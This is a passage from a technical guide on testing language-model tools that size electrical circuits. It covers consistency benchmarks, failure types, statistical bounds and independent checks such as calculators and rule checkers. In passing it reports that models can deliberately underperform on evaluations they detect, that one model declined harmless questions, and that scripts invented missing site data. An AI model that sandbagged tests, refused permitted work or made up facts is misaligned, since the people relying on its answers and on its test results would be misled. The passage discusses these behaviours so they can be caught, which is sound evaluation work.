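Most of these studies report how often a model is right on a single attempt. A firm that sizes thousands of circuits also needs to know whether the model will be right again when someone else words the question differently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this in November 2026 on 18 models, including the newest from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Its 544 questions are easy for people and unrelated to wiring. They are divided into 136 groups of four, and the questions in each group set the same task with different details.

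Each model answered every question six times, without tools. A model that was right five times out of six had a single-try accuracy of 83% on that question. Its chance of four correct answers in a row was 33%, because only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four of the six attempts leave out the wrong one. Kelly and colleagues multiplied the four-in-a-row chances for the four questions in a group to get the probability that the model gets all 16 answers right, four for each question.

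| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers in a group correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 scored less than 7 points below GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29 points below it on consistency. A small part of that gap arose because Opus 5.5 declined to answer some harmless questions.

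On average, about half of the lost consistency came from questions that a model got wrong every time and half from questions that it sometimes got right, but the split varied between models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on one attempt and 97.5% on four in a row, so it repeated nearly all its mistakes, and asking it the same question again would rarely expose an error.

Rewording questions exposes more failures. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a group of four similar questions, it usually failed on only one and answered the other three correctly every time. If the same holds for wiring, a model that sizes a cable correctly for a 40-ampere load may still fail on a very similar question about 45 amperes.

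The error rates would overstate how often models make mistakes in everyday use, because the team kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong. Individual volunteers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, below the single-try scores of the leading models.

### Photographs and drawings

Visual mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers in the same test. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). In 16% of the failed cases, the model was wrong about an object that was partly hidden or overlapping another, as wires in an old junction box often are.

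Extra reasoning helps less with images than with calculations. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its consistency rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual questions. A firm that raises its model's reasoning effort will therefore probably see more benefit on cable calculations than on photographs of fuse boxes.

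Different models can also overlook the same things. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found that eight models from different developers all failed the same 461 of 2,876 visual questions in each of three runs. The researchers later added GPT-6 Astra, which came first outright in 11 of 21 visual abilities but was behind Qwen-3.8-Max on colour perception, the ability used to distinguish a neutral from a live conductor in a photograph.

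The worst scores come from puzzles that require a systematic search of the image, such as counting separate regions or following a path. Following a circuit across a crowded diagram requires much the same skill. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of 85 puzzles and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, while three people averaged 96.1%. Both models now have successors, and each task had only five puzzles, so the results for any one task are rough.

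Models read the text on building drawings far better than the symbols. *AECV-Bench* (Kondratenko, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, all from late 2025. The best accuracy on questions about printed text was 95%. When the models had to count the doors or windows on 120 floor plans, they often got the exact number on only 40% to 55% of plans. The counting rules treated a double door as two doors and a French door as a window, so some errors may come from these definitions rather than poor vision. Electrical plans also have intricate symbols, and a small mark can distinguish a weatherproof socket from an ordinary one.

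It is not known whether models read electrical plans as badly as they read floor plans. *Enginuity* (2026) says that electrical schematics and other engineering diagrams have been evaluated relatively little, and its own diagrams come from vehicle service manuals. Until someone tests models on house wiring plans, the floor-plan results are the best available warning that a model may read every label correctly and still miscount the sockets.

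### Six types of failure

The failures in these studies fall into six types, and each has an equivalent in wiring. The wiring examples below are illustrations, because nobody has measured how common each type is in electrical advice.

| Type of failure | Evidence | Equivalent in wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong jurisdiction or edition | Most models scored lower when the prompt did not name Hong Kong (Qiu and colleagues) | American conductor colours for a British house |
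| Missing fact not requested | Small models gave a verdict when they should have answered "cannot determine" (Yang and colleagues) | A cable size for a charger, with no question about the wiring method |
| Limit misjudged | A script cleared a 10-foot trench that needed protection against collapse (Uddin) | A 40-ampere cable approved for 42 amperes |
| Right answer for a wrong reason | Only 29 of 216 explanations were sound (Yang and colleagues) | The correct breaker, chosen to suit the appliance and not the cable |
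| Invented value | Scripts made up soil types, weights and strengths (Uddin) | An assumed 30 °C for a loft that reaches 50 °C |
| Misread image | 73% of wrong answers were visual errors (Kelly and colleagues) | Two overlapping cables counted as one |

**Wrong jurisdiction or edition.** Grok's score fell by 6.25 percentage points, or 25 questions out of 400, when the prompt did not mention Hong Kong. One of the open questions illustrates how this happens. Exit doors in Hong Kong must open outwards if they serve more than 30 people, while the usual American threshold is 50. For a room that holds 40, the American answer would look professional but be wrong in Hong Kong. New editions of a code may cause similar mistakes, because most of the text a model learned from still describes the old rule. In 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues analysed, the model had answered the familiar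 version of a question and missed a changed detail, such as an altered condition in a well-known riddle.

Models seldom state that they can't answer. In a study by Kelly and colleagues, only 4% of wrong responses gave no definite answer. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative in 39% of their failed cases, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. The study did not check how often the models hedge when they are right, so the tone of an answer doesn't establish whether it is correct. Training may be partly responsible, since Shi and colleagues note that fine-tuning on example answers teaches a model to reply every time, even when the question goes beyond its knowledge.

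The trench script allowed workers into a trench exactly 10 feet deep in ordinary soil, because it required protection only for anything deeper. The regulation generally requires protection from 5 feet. The script applied its limit consistently and printed a clear verdict, so only a user who knew the real figure would have noticed the error.

A test that marks only final answers counts a correct answer as a success even when the reasoning behind it is wrong. In Uddin's study, a worker asked whether a guardrail was strong enough to lean on. The script used made-up values for the rail's strength (500 newtons) and the worker's weight (687 newtons), and correctly rejected the rail. It never applied the actual requirement, which is that a guardrail must withstand 890 newtons regardless of who leans on it. It would have approved the same rail for a 50-kilogram worker, who weighs about 490 newtons.

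Uddin's scripts relied on made-up site data in 64.7% of cases for the safety manager's requests, 82% for the foreman's and 87.3% for the worker's. These figures overstate how often models would invent data on their own, because the instructions told them to fill in realistic values for anything missing. The worker's requests also left out facts by design. The pattern is still a concern for wiring advice, since the people who know least about a circuit are the most likely to leave out important details.

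Many of the errors models make in reading images are small. In 40% of all the failed cases Kelly and colleagues examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. An error that small would be harmless in a count of ceiling lights, but not in a count of the loaded cables in a bundle.

One wrong answer can involve several types of error. Suppose a user does not mention that a cable runs through a hot loft, and the model assumes an air temperature of 30 °C and approves a cable that is too thin. It has failed to ask for a missing fact, invented a value and misjudged a limit. Anyone counting failures should record the earliest mistake, in this case the missing question, because correcting it would have prevented the others.

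Better models will probably misjudge fewer limits and misread fewer images. They will help less when a question omits the country or the wiring method, because even a perfect model would have to ask for the missing fact before answering.

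## Building a test and deciding how many cases it needs

No public test covers wiring rules, so a firm that wants to know how often a model sizes circuits dangerously has to build its own.

### Collecting the cases

Most of the cases should come from the operational profile, meaning the cases that come up in real use and how often each kind occurs. A firm that installs car chargers can draw a random sample of last year's jobs and enter each one as its electricians would have, abbreviations and missing facts included. Cases that experts invent tend to resemble one another. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 messages from real chatbot users. The average similarity was 0.18 within the public sets but 0.057 between those sets and the real messages. The statistical point applies to wiring too, even though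 those sets are meant to be unusual. A test that finds no errors puts no limit on the error rate in use unless its cases resemble the real ones.

A random sample will contain few of the rarest and most dangerous jobs. If one job in 1,000 has a cable bundled with several others in a hot loft, 3,000 random jobs will include about three of them. The firm should therefore add, say, 300 such cases and score them as a separate group. To get an overall error rate, it multiplies each group's rate by that group's share of real jobs and adds the results. Six dangerous errors in the 300 loft cases would be a rate of 2% but would add only 0.002 percentage points to the overall rate, so the group needs its own limit on dangerous errors.

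Two qualified people then work out the answer to each case, without seeing each other's answer or the model's. Qiu and colleagues instead had experts correct GPT-5's drafts, and it is easy to accept a plausible answer that is already on the page. Yang and colleagues worked in a safer order, setting the correct label from the manufacturer's documents before having a model put the scenario into everyday language. They also checked by hand whether a scenario accidentally broke another rule. A wiring test needs the same check, since a case with a sound cable might have the wrong breaker.

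The cases must stay private, or developers may train a later model on them. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and held back the rest. With a hosted model, every test run sends the questions to the supplier, so the firm needs a contract that forbids training on them. The firm should also keep some cases unused for the next version.

Before the first run, the firm writes down the pass rule: how many cases it will use, which errors count as dangerous, and how many dangerous errors it will allow overall and in each group. Kaur recommends registering such criteria in advance.

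Finally, the firm tests the whole product. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a system together with its prompts, tools, interfaces and guardrails. A model that does well when a programmer queries it directly can still fail inside an app that retrieves an old code edition or drops the entry for thermal insulation. The test should run on a phone if electricians will use the tool on one.

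### The car charger as test items

The charger circuit works well for test items because a difference of one ampere changes the answer. The 2023 NEC applies to the house in each item below unless the item names another place. The terminals are marked 75 °C, and the cable runs alone at 30 °C with no thermal insulation around it.

| Item | What the electrician enters | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
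| Exactly at the limit | 44 A charger, NM-B cable | 6 AWG, 60 A breaker |
| Just over the limit | 45 A charger, NM-B cable | 4 AWG, 60 A breaker |
| Other wiring method | 45 A charger, separate wires in conduit | 6 AWG, 60 A breaker |
| Missing fact | 45 A charger, no wiring method | Ask for the wiring method |
| Irrelevant gap | 45 A charger, NM-B cable, no make of car | 4 AWG, 60 A breaker |
| Other jurisdiction | 45 A charger, NM-B cable, house in New York City | Decline, because the city uses another edition with its own amendments |

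With the 125% margin, a 44-ampere charger needs a cable that can carry 44 × 1.25 = 55 amperes, which is exactly the ampacity of 6 AWG NM-B. A 45-ampere charger needs 56.25 amperes, so 6 AWG is too small. Both chargers use the same size breaker, so the breaker size does not indicate that the cable must change.

A tool that always answered "6 AWG, 60 A" would get two of these six items right. The firm should therefore score the 44- and 45-ampere items as a pair and give credit only if both are correct. There is good reason to suspect that models recognise familiar questions without working through them. In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked models which repair should follow from readings on industrial equipment. They then reversed the comparisons, turning "above" into "below", so that the original repair no longer followed and "None of the above" became correct. None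 of the eight models chose it more than 24% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, which scored highest on the original questions, still gave the old answer to 63% of the reversed ones.

The test should also search systematically for missing facts that lead to unsafe advice. *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents that must act on incomplete evidence. Each task starts with complete evidence and has two versions, one where acting is safe and one where it is unsafe. The benchmark then removes critical facts one at a time, with irrelevant facts removed as a control, and moves on to pairs and larger combinations until the agent does something unsafe. The score is the smallest number of missing facts that causes an unsafe action. The charger form has six entries, which gives six single omissions, 15 pairs and 63 combinations in all. If leaving out one entry is enough to make the tool recommend a cable that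 is too thin, the simplest remedy is probably to make that entry compulsory. The controls show whether the tool asks a question whenever anything is missing.

### Scoring an answer

Each answer needs several marks, kept apart.

**Severity.** The marker records whether each answer is correct, costly, a harmless breach of the code, or dangerous. The pass rule depends on the number of dangerous errors, because in an average many good answers can offset one that leaves out the earth connection. Raza and colleagues use overrides to prevent this. By default, a system's safety rating drops to the lowest band if 20% or more of its actions are unsafe, however well it does otherwise. That threshold is far too lenient for wiring. It is 200 times the charger tool's limit of 0.1%, which assumes that reviewers miss 10% of dangerous errors.

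The test should measure separately how often the tool asks for a missing fact and how often it refuses when no fact is missing. A single abstention rate that combines the two is hard to interpret. By default, Raza and colleagues give their top band to systems that abstain on 10% to 30% of questions. If 40% of real requests lacked a critical fact, a tool that abstained on 20% of requests would have guessed on at least half of the incomplete ones and could still get the top band. The tool should earn full marks only if it names the missing fact, because advice to consult a qualified electrician doesn't help a user who already is one.

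The marker checks the cited clause separately from the cable size. If the model gives the correct size, 4 AWG, but cites the wrong clause, the mistake does no harm on that job. The size may be right by luck, though, so the firm should test the model on similar circuits before trusting it. A correct citation is only modest evidence of sound reasoning, because a model can attach the right section number to a size it reached some other way.

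To check consistency, the firm runs each case several times and also rewords it. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a study of how models respond to harmful requests, found that a single run agreed with the majority of 20 runs 92.5% of the time, and three runs agreed 95% of the time. It recommends at least three runs per prompt. For wiring, though, the firm should not score the majority answer. If four runs correctly give 4 AWG and one gives 6 AWG, one electrician in five would be told to use cable that is too thin. The firm should count that case as one-fifth of a dangerous error in the average rate and list it as unstable. If the pass rule counts whole cases, any dangerous run should fail the case.

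Rewording the questions is the harder test. In De Silva and colleagues' ten-option version, no model scored above 51.5% for consistency between the original questions and altered ones. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) points out that a stable answer is not necessarily correct.

If the firm runs each case more than once, it has to say whether it is counting cases or answers. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so the rate per response, which is what a user experiences, is unknown.

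### Who or what marks the answers

The best way to mark a cable size is with a short program that compares the product's answer with the answer key. This works if the product puts the conductor, breaker and any missing fact into separate fields. Explanations, warnings and free-text replies still need a reader.

Measures of text similarity cannot be used for that. Qiu and colleagues tried four, of which three correlated moderately with the experts' ratings for clarity but none with their ratings for accuracy, so a high score may partly reflect good writing.

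A second model interprets answers better, but often scores them too high. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to grade a chatbot's answers to students' questions about university policy. On a scale from 0 to 2, GPT-5.4 gave an average of 1.44 for correctness, while human raters gave 1.24. Its agreement with them on individual answers was only slightly better than chance. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that models without a reference answer were generally poor at identifying safety problems in advice in regulated fields such as finance.

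Models also tend to favour their own text, according to earlier research reviewed in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026). *BenGER* (2026), a test on German law, found that GPT-5.4-mini passed a statistical test of whether it could replace an expert marker on solutions written by people, but failed it on solutions written by models. A wiring test contains only solutions written by models.

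Supplying the official answer helps a model marker a great deal. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model given the fire agency's own answers marked responses to questions about Korean fire-safety law and agreed with human markers 88.3% of the time. In most disagreements, the model rejected an answer that people accepted, which is the safer error. It passed only about 3% of wrong answers (0.9 of every 28). By contrast, in *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026), two experts accepted a model's marks in only 74% and 71% of cases. The study counts that as support for the model marker, but those rates are too low for a test that must find one dangerous answer in 1,000.

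The firm can test how well its marker catches dangerous answers by planting, say, 200 known ones among the answers to be marked. If the marker catches a share *s* of them, the firm should divide any upper limit on the error rate by *s*. Catching 97% raises the limit by only about 3%, while catching half doubles it. The planted answers must resemble the model's real mistakes, or *s* will be too high. A program can mark the fields, a model with the answer key can screen the prose, and an electrician can read everything the model flags plus a random sample of what it passes.

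### Questions on which experts disagree

Qiu and colleagues left out disputed questions, which makes the scores cleaner but the test easier than real work, because electricians still face disputed cases.

A third expert can settle a dispute caused by an arithmetic error or a misread table. If the experts still disagree, the firm should keep the case and change its correct answer. For 6 AWG NM-B on a 48-ampere charger, that answer could be 4 AWG, which everyone accepts, or a statement that officials differ and the local authority must decide. The firm then reports the error rate twice, once without the disputed cases and once with every doubtful answer counted as dangerous. Suppose a tool makes no clear errors in 3,000 cases but gives the doubtful answer in 12. Its observed error rate is either zero or 0.4%, and more testing will not narrow that gap. The firm must either accept the disputed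 practice or exclude those jobs from the permitted task.

### How many cases

Suppose that the tool makes a dangerous error with probability *p* on each case, and that the cases are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* cases without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is about 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean cases the bound is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%. A tool with an error rate above the bound could still produce the same clean result, but would do so less than one time in 20.

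| Rate the test must rule out | Cases needed with no dangerous errors | Cases needed with one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 4,740 |
| 1 in 4,000 | 11,982 | About 19,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | About 47,400 |

The figures for one error come from the same reasoning, with the chance of exactly one error added to the chance of none. The 1 in 4,000 row shows the limit for a firm whose reviewers miss 40% of dangerous errors, so weak review quadruples the number of cases the test needs.

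Small tests are easy to pass by luck. Kaur calculates that a model with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 would get through 520 cases without an error 59% of the time. Larger tests can reject good tools. A tool that errs in 1 of 2,000 designs, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 cases without an error. For a tool that errs in 1 of 10,000, the chance is 74%. Allowing one error raises that tool's chance of passing to 92%, but the test then needs 4,740 cases.

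The firm must choose between these plans before it starts. Suppose it runs 2,995 cases, finds one error, and then adds 1,745 more to try to pass under the other plan. A tool with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 now has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

Each group of rare cases needs its own calculation. If a type of job makes up 1% of the profile, 3,000 random cases contain about 30 of it, and a model that makes no errors on those 30 has an upper bound of 9.5% on its error rate for that job. Thirty cases will expose a model that always gets the job wrong, but a model that gets it wrong one time in 20 has a 21% chance of getting all 30 right.

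### When the cases are related

It is tempting to reach 3,000 cases by taking 300 circuits and writing ten variants of each. If the tool handles one variant correctly, however, it will probably handle the others too, so each extra variant adds less information than a new circuit. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies the usual correction, which Kish developed for surveys in 1965. With *m* variants per circuit and a correlation of ρ between their results, the firm divides the number of cases by the design effect:

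design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

At an assumed correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 3,000 cases are then equivalent to about 545 independent cases, and the upper bound after a run with no failures rises from 0.1% to about 0.55%. To get back to 0.1% with ten variants each, the firm would need about 1,650 circuits and 16,500 cases.

The true correlation could be higher. De Silva and colleagues built 5,180 of their questions from 118 maintenance rules and measured a correlation of 0.896 between questions from the same rule. By this formula, the 5,180 questions carried about as much information as 130 independent ones. Running the same case again adds even less information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten judgements of the same answer by one model carried as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent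 judgements.

The corrected count is a rough guide, as Kaur warns. The correction describes how much an average varies, not the chance of seeing no errors. A standard model in which the error rate differs from circuit to circuit (the beta-binomial) gives a bound of about 0.34% for the same 300 circuits, so 0.55% is cautious. Textbook confidence intervals, however, can be too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that, of the methods it compared on clustered questions, only a Bayesian model that allowed for the clusters gave intervals as reliable as their stated confidence level.

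None of these methods can show how dangerous errors cluster if the test finds none, so the firm must assume a correlation or estimate one from less serious mistakes. If it has no basis for a figure, it should count each circuit once, however many variants it has. Three hundred circuits with no dangerous errors then support a bound of 1%. Variants are still worth writing because they reveal faults that a single wording would miss.

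### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing alone cannot establish the failure rates that aircraft and nuclear plants require. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a flight computer that is allowed to fail on only one ten-hour flight in a billion. It would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing, so engineers running 10,000 copies continuously would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

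Finding and fixing faults does not shorten the testing time enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the improvement seen in six real programs to the reliability a flight computer needs, and calculated that finding the last fault that must be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Combining several programs helps only if they fail independently. If three programs each failed independently on one input in a million, a majority vote would correct nearly every error, and two programs would fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson gave a million inputs to 27 separately written versions of one program, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. To show that such joint failures are rare enough, engineers would need the same impossibly long test.

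*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a formula for the chance that software that has not yet failed will keep working. If an observer starts with no opinion about the software and sees it run for a time *t*₀ without failure, the chance that it runs without failure for a further time *t* is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000. The same formula applies roughly to designs. A charger tool that has completed 3,000 cases without a dangerous error has an even chance of completing 3,000 more, but only a 3% chance of producing 100,000 designs without such an error.

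An observer who starts with a strong belief in the software can be more confident, but most of that confidence then comes from the belief rather than the test. Littlewood and Strigini consider the usual grounds for such a belief, including a developer's good record. If a method has succeeded on all of ten earlier products, their formula gives it an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding on the next, which is good but far below the certainty that a flight computer needs.

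They also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, possibly worse than the old one. A firm that finds a dangerous error and rewrites the tool's instructions therefore has a new tool. The cases the old version passed are only weak evidence about the new one, and passing the case that failed shows little more than that someone fixed that case, so the firm needs to test the new version on new cases.

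None of this rules out the charger test. Butler and Finelli concede that engineers can measure even extreme reliability if a system receives inputs rarely and a test takes much less time than the interval between them. A cable-sizing tool meets both conditions. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that a developer who only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that the method can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

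The number of wiring cases in a test is limited by the time electricians need to write the answers. If two electricians each spend ten minutes on a case, 3,000 cases take 1,000 hours, which a large contractor or a software supplier could pay for. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million would take three million cases and a million hours. Testing can therefore support a claim of about 1 in 1,000, and perhaps 1 in 10,000, for a tool whose work someone else checks. It cannot support using a language model as the only protection against a fire. Braband and Schäbe conclude that assessors of safety systems containing AI must analyse the model itself, because it is so hard to collect enough hours of failure-free operation, but nobody yet knows how to do that analysis for a model with billions of parameters.

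### What changes with a language model

The arguments from 1993 depend on the software staying the same, but a supplier can replace a hosted model without notice, and the newer version may be worse at a particular job. De Silva and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5.8 percentage points lower on their maintenance questions than a version released in February 2025, although it was better at general science. The firm should record the exact version it tested and treat any other as untested.

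The jobs can also change while the model stays the same. Suppose the tool makes dangerous errors in 2% of designs for 48-ampere chargers on NM-B cable and in 0.05% of all others. If those chargers make up 1% of jobs, the overall rate is 0.07%, which is under the limit. If they grow to 5% of jobs, the overall rate rises to 0.15%, and the original test result no longer applies because it was based on the earlier mix of jobs.

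A model may also behave differently when a request looks like a test. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect. For a wiring tool, the greater worry is that it will answer neat, exam-style questions more carefully than a hurried message from a building site. Adding more exam-style cases would not help, because they would all measure the more careful behaviour. Nobody appears to have looked for this effect in cable sizing, and there is less reason to expect it there than in tests of whether a model is dangerous, but guarding against it takes little effort. The firm can copy the wording of real requests, send the test cases through ordinary user accounts during the day's normal work, and have electricians mark a sample of real answers by the same rules. If the tool does clearly worse on the real jobs, the firm should trust that result over the test's.

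## Calculators, rule checkers and electrical tests as independent checks

If a charger design tool makes a dangerous error in 1 of every 1,000 designs, and an independent check catches nine in ten of those errors, 1 in 10,000 designs will still contain one. A check is independent if it does not rely on the model and is unlikely to fail for the same reason. A cable calculator does not rely on the model's arithmetic, but if the model enters the inputs, the result still depends on the model getting them right.

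### A fallback, a supervisor or redundancy

ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report on AI in safety systems that the Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted, describes three ways to build a safe system around an AI component: a conventional fallback, a supervisor that enforces limits, and redundancy. Developers can use one alone or combine them.

A **fallback** takes over when a monitor detects that the AI may be failing. In the house with a 100-ampere supply, 80 amperes of other load and a 48-ampere charger, a model decides when to charge. A relay switches the charger off if the meter readings stop or the receiving program cannot interpret the model's reply. In a design office, the equivalent is to pass the job to an electrician without a suggested cable size. The monitor is the weak point because it can miss failures. According to the technical report, classifiers often fail silently, giving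 wrong outputs with high confidence, and a wrong cable size in a well-formatted reply would not trigger the fallback.

A **supervisor** can work without detecting that the model has failed. In the same house, a few lines of ordinary code subtract the measured load from 100 amperes and cap the charging current at the remainder. If the model requests 48 amperes while the house is using 80, the charger gets at most 20. The protection depends on the meter and on how quickly the program reacts.

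Tight limits have a drawback, according to the technical report, because the AI may end up imitating the limiter. This applies to cable sizing, since a limiter that rules out every undersized cable has to calculate the minimum size, and the firm might as well install that size. That is a good argument for leaving the sizing to a calculator and using the model to read the request, which is the messy part of the job.

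With **redundancy**, two or more components solve the same problem and a voter compares their answers. A firm might require two sizing methods to agree before a design proceeds. The technical report recommends making the components different, such as by using separate teams, training data or technologies. A developer who relies on redundancy for safety should also show that the components do not fail from a common cause. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) presented a draft of the technical report and put redundancy last, for cases where no fallback or limits are known. This rarely applies to cable sizing, because the limits are printed in a table.

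### A charger design from message to cable

Suppose an electrician in Oklahoma, which uses the 2023 NEC, sends this message: "48-amp charger in the garage, 90 feet from the panel; NM-B through the attic, which reaches 50 °C; no other cables alongside; 75 °C terminals." A layered tool could handle it as follows.

1. The model copies each fact into a form and quotes the words it relied on. Ordinary code confirms that those words appear in the message.
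2. The program checks that every entry is present and plausible. The message does not mention thermal insulation, so the program asks about it and gives no cable size until it has an answer. The model may leave an entry blank but may not fill it with a guess.
3. The electrician confirms the completed form.
4. A conventional calculator multiplies 48 by 1.25 to get 60 amperes and selects 4 AWG. For the hot attic, the code lets it start from the 90 °C column (95 amperes) and multiply by 0.82, which gives 78. NM-B may not exceed its 60 °C rating, so the result is 70 amperes, which is enough. The 180 feet of wire out and back has a resistance of about 0.055 ohms and loses 2.7 volts at 48 amperes. That is 1.1% of 240 volts, within the 3% that the NEC suggests.
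5. A separate rule checker looks up the edition in force at the address and tests the finished design against it. Is the breaker rated for at least 60 amperes? Does the column match the wiring method? Is there an earth conductor? If the answer to any of these is no, it rejects the design and cites the section.
6. The program prints the result itself, because a model that turns "4 AWG" into a friendly paragraph has a fresh chance to change it.

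*From Natural Language to Real Schematics* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for designing power converters that uses several of these steps. Conventional code calculates the component values, and a circuit simulator tests the result. When a model interprets a datasheet, the program checks its interpretation against the original text. If the system runs out of attempts, it lists the unresolved items. The share of components that passed verification rose from 22.2% with a model alone to 98.6% with the system, although the full case studies covered only two converters.

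### The errors that remain

The most serious remaining error is a wrong fact at the start. Suppose the electrician writes that the run begins in conduit and finishes in NM-B, but the model records only "conduit". The calculator uses the 75 °C column and selects 6 AWG, which is rated for 65 amperes. The voltage drop is 1.8%, and the rule checker reports no violations. Both programs have worked correctly for a run entirely in conduit, which is not the run the electrician described. The quotation check also passes, because the word "conduit" is in the message.

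The electrician could catch this mistake only on the confirmation screen, and a busy person may click straight through it. It is safer to have the electrician pick the wiring method from a list that includes "more than one", so that the model has nothing to interpret. For a job this standard, a firm may need only a form and a calculator, without a model.

Suppose the model working alone makes dangerous errors in 1% of designs, half from misread facts and half from arithmetic or misapplied rules. A flawless calculator and rule checker would cut the rate to 0.5% but no lower, because they would still be working from the misread facts.

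The calculator and the rule checker can also share a fault. If both read ampacities from one file and someone has typed 65 instead of 55, the checker will approve the calculator's mistake. Having two people enter the tables separately reduces this risk. A rule checker also can't settle a disputed rule. Officials disagree about whether 6 AWG NM-B is acceptable for a 48-ampere charger, but the checker will apply its programmer's preferred reading to every job without flagging the disagreement.

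### Evidence from three kinds of verifier

The clearest measurement of what a verifier adds comes from structural engineering. In *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a model proposed dimensions for beams, trusses and frames. A conventional program calculated the stresses and deflections, and a design-code checker listed each violation and its size. The model then used that list to revise the design, up to ten times.

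Without this feedback, the designs complied in 25 of 44 cases (56.8%), whether they came from a single prompt, one model with tools or five cooperating agents. With feedback, 98.6% of 440 runs complied, and the designs used about 5.8% less material. About six runs failed, all on frames whose basic layout the loop could not change, and the system marked each one as failed. Replacing DeepSeek V4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no detectable difference, although the comparison covered only five cases.

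The team also tested the calculation program itself on ten standard problems with known or separately computed answers, and required its errors to stay below limits of 1% to 3%. A wiring firm could easily do the same by working out ten circuits by hand and checking its calculator against them after every change to the calculator.

The 98.6% comes from the same code checker that guided the repairs, so a defect it doesn't test for counts as compliance. The team has left a blind comparison by registered engineers to future work. The checker also can't detect a wrong span. Luo and colleagues report that models confuse a span with the total length or get the direction of a load wrong, so their system draws the structure and waits for the user to confirm it. A script gave that confirmation in the experiments, so they don't show how often a person would spot the mistake.

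A verifier for live equipment also needs data on the equipment's current state. In *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) tested commands such as "set machine speed to 100 RPM", which is safe when a protective light beam is clear and dangerous when something blocks it. They built 15 pairs of cases in which the same command was right in one state and wrong in the other, and gave a model credit only if it judged both cases correctly.

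None of four small open models could reliably judge the 15 pairs from the command alone, even with the safety rules in the prompt. No model could have, because the two prompts in each pair were identical. Some replies mentioned that a value was missing and then assumed one. Once the models received the machine's state, they judged 13, 11, 4 and 0 pairs correctly. A simple program that applied the rules judged all 15 correctly, but the expected answers came from the same rules, so this shows only that the inputs were sufficient.

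In these tests every state value was current, complete and correct. But a real sensor can stick, or the state can change between the check and the action. Re-energising a circuit after a repair raises the same problem, because the record may show that the electrician has finished while a colleague still has a hand in the junction box.

Formal verification goes further than testing because it can prove that a program keeps a stated property for every possible sequence of inputs. It would suit a load controller whose code came from a language model, since the proof does not depend on who wrote the program. *ESBMC-PLC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) applies it to ladder diagrams, a notation used for many industrial safety interlocks. Of 241 programs, the tool proved 127 safe, found violations in 90 and rejected 17 that used unsupported features. The other seven were safe only if a certain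 number never overflowed. After the team corrected one of the expected answers, no verdict contradicted them, and a separate verifier gave the same verdict on all 207 programs it could run.

One example is a stairwell light supplied with a commercial controller board. A push button is meant to switch the light on, but it never works because one instruction sets the switch and the next clears it within the same cycle, and nothing in the diagram shows this.

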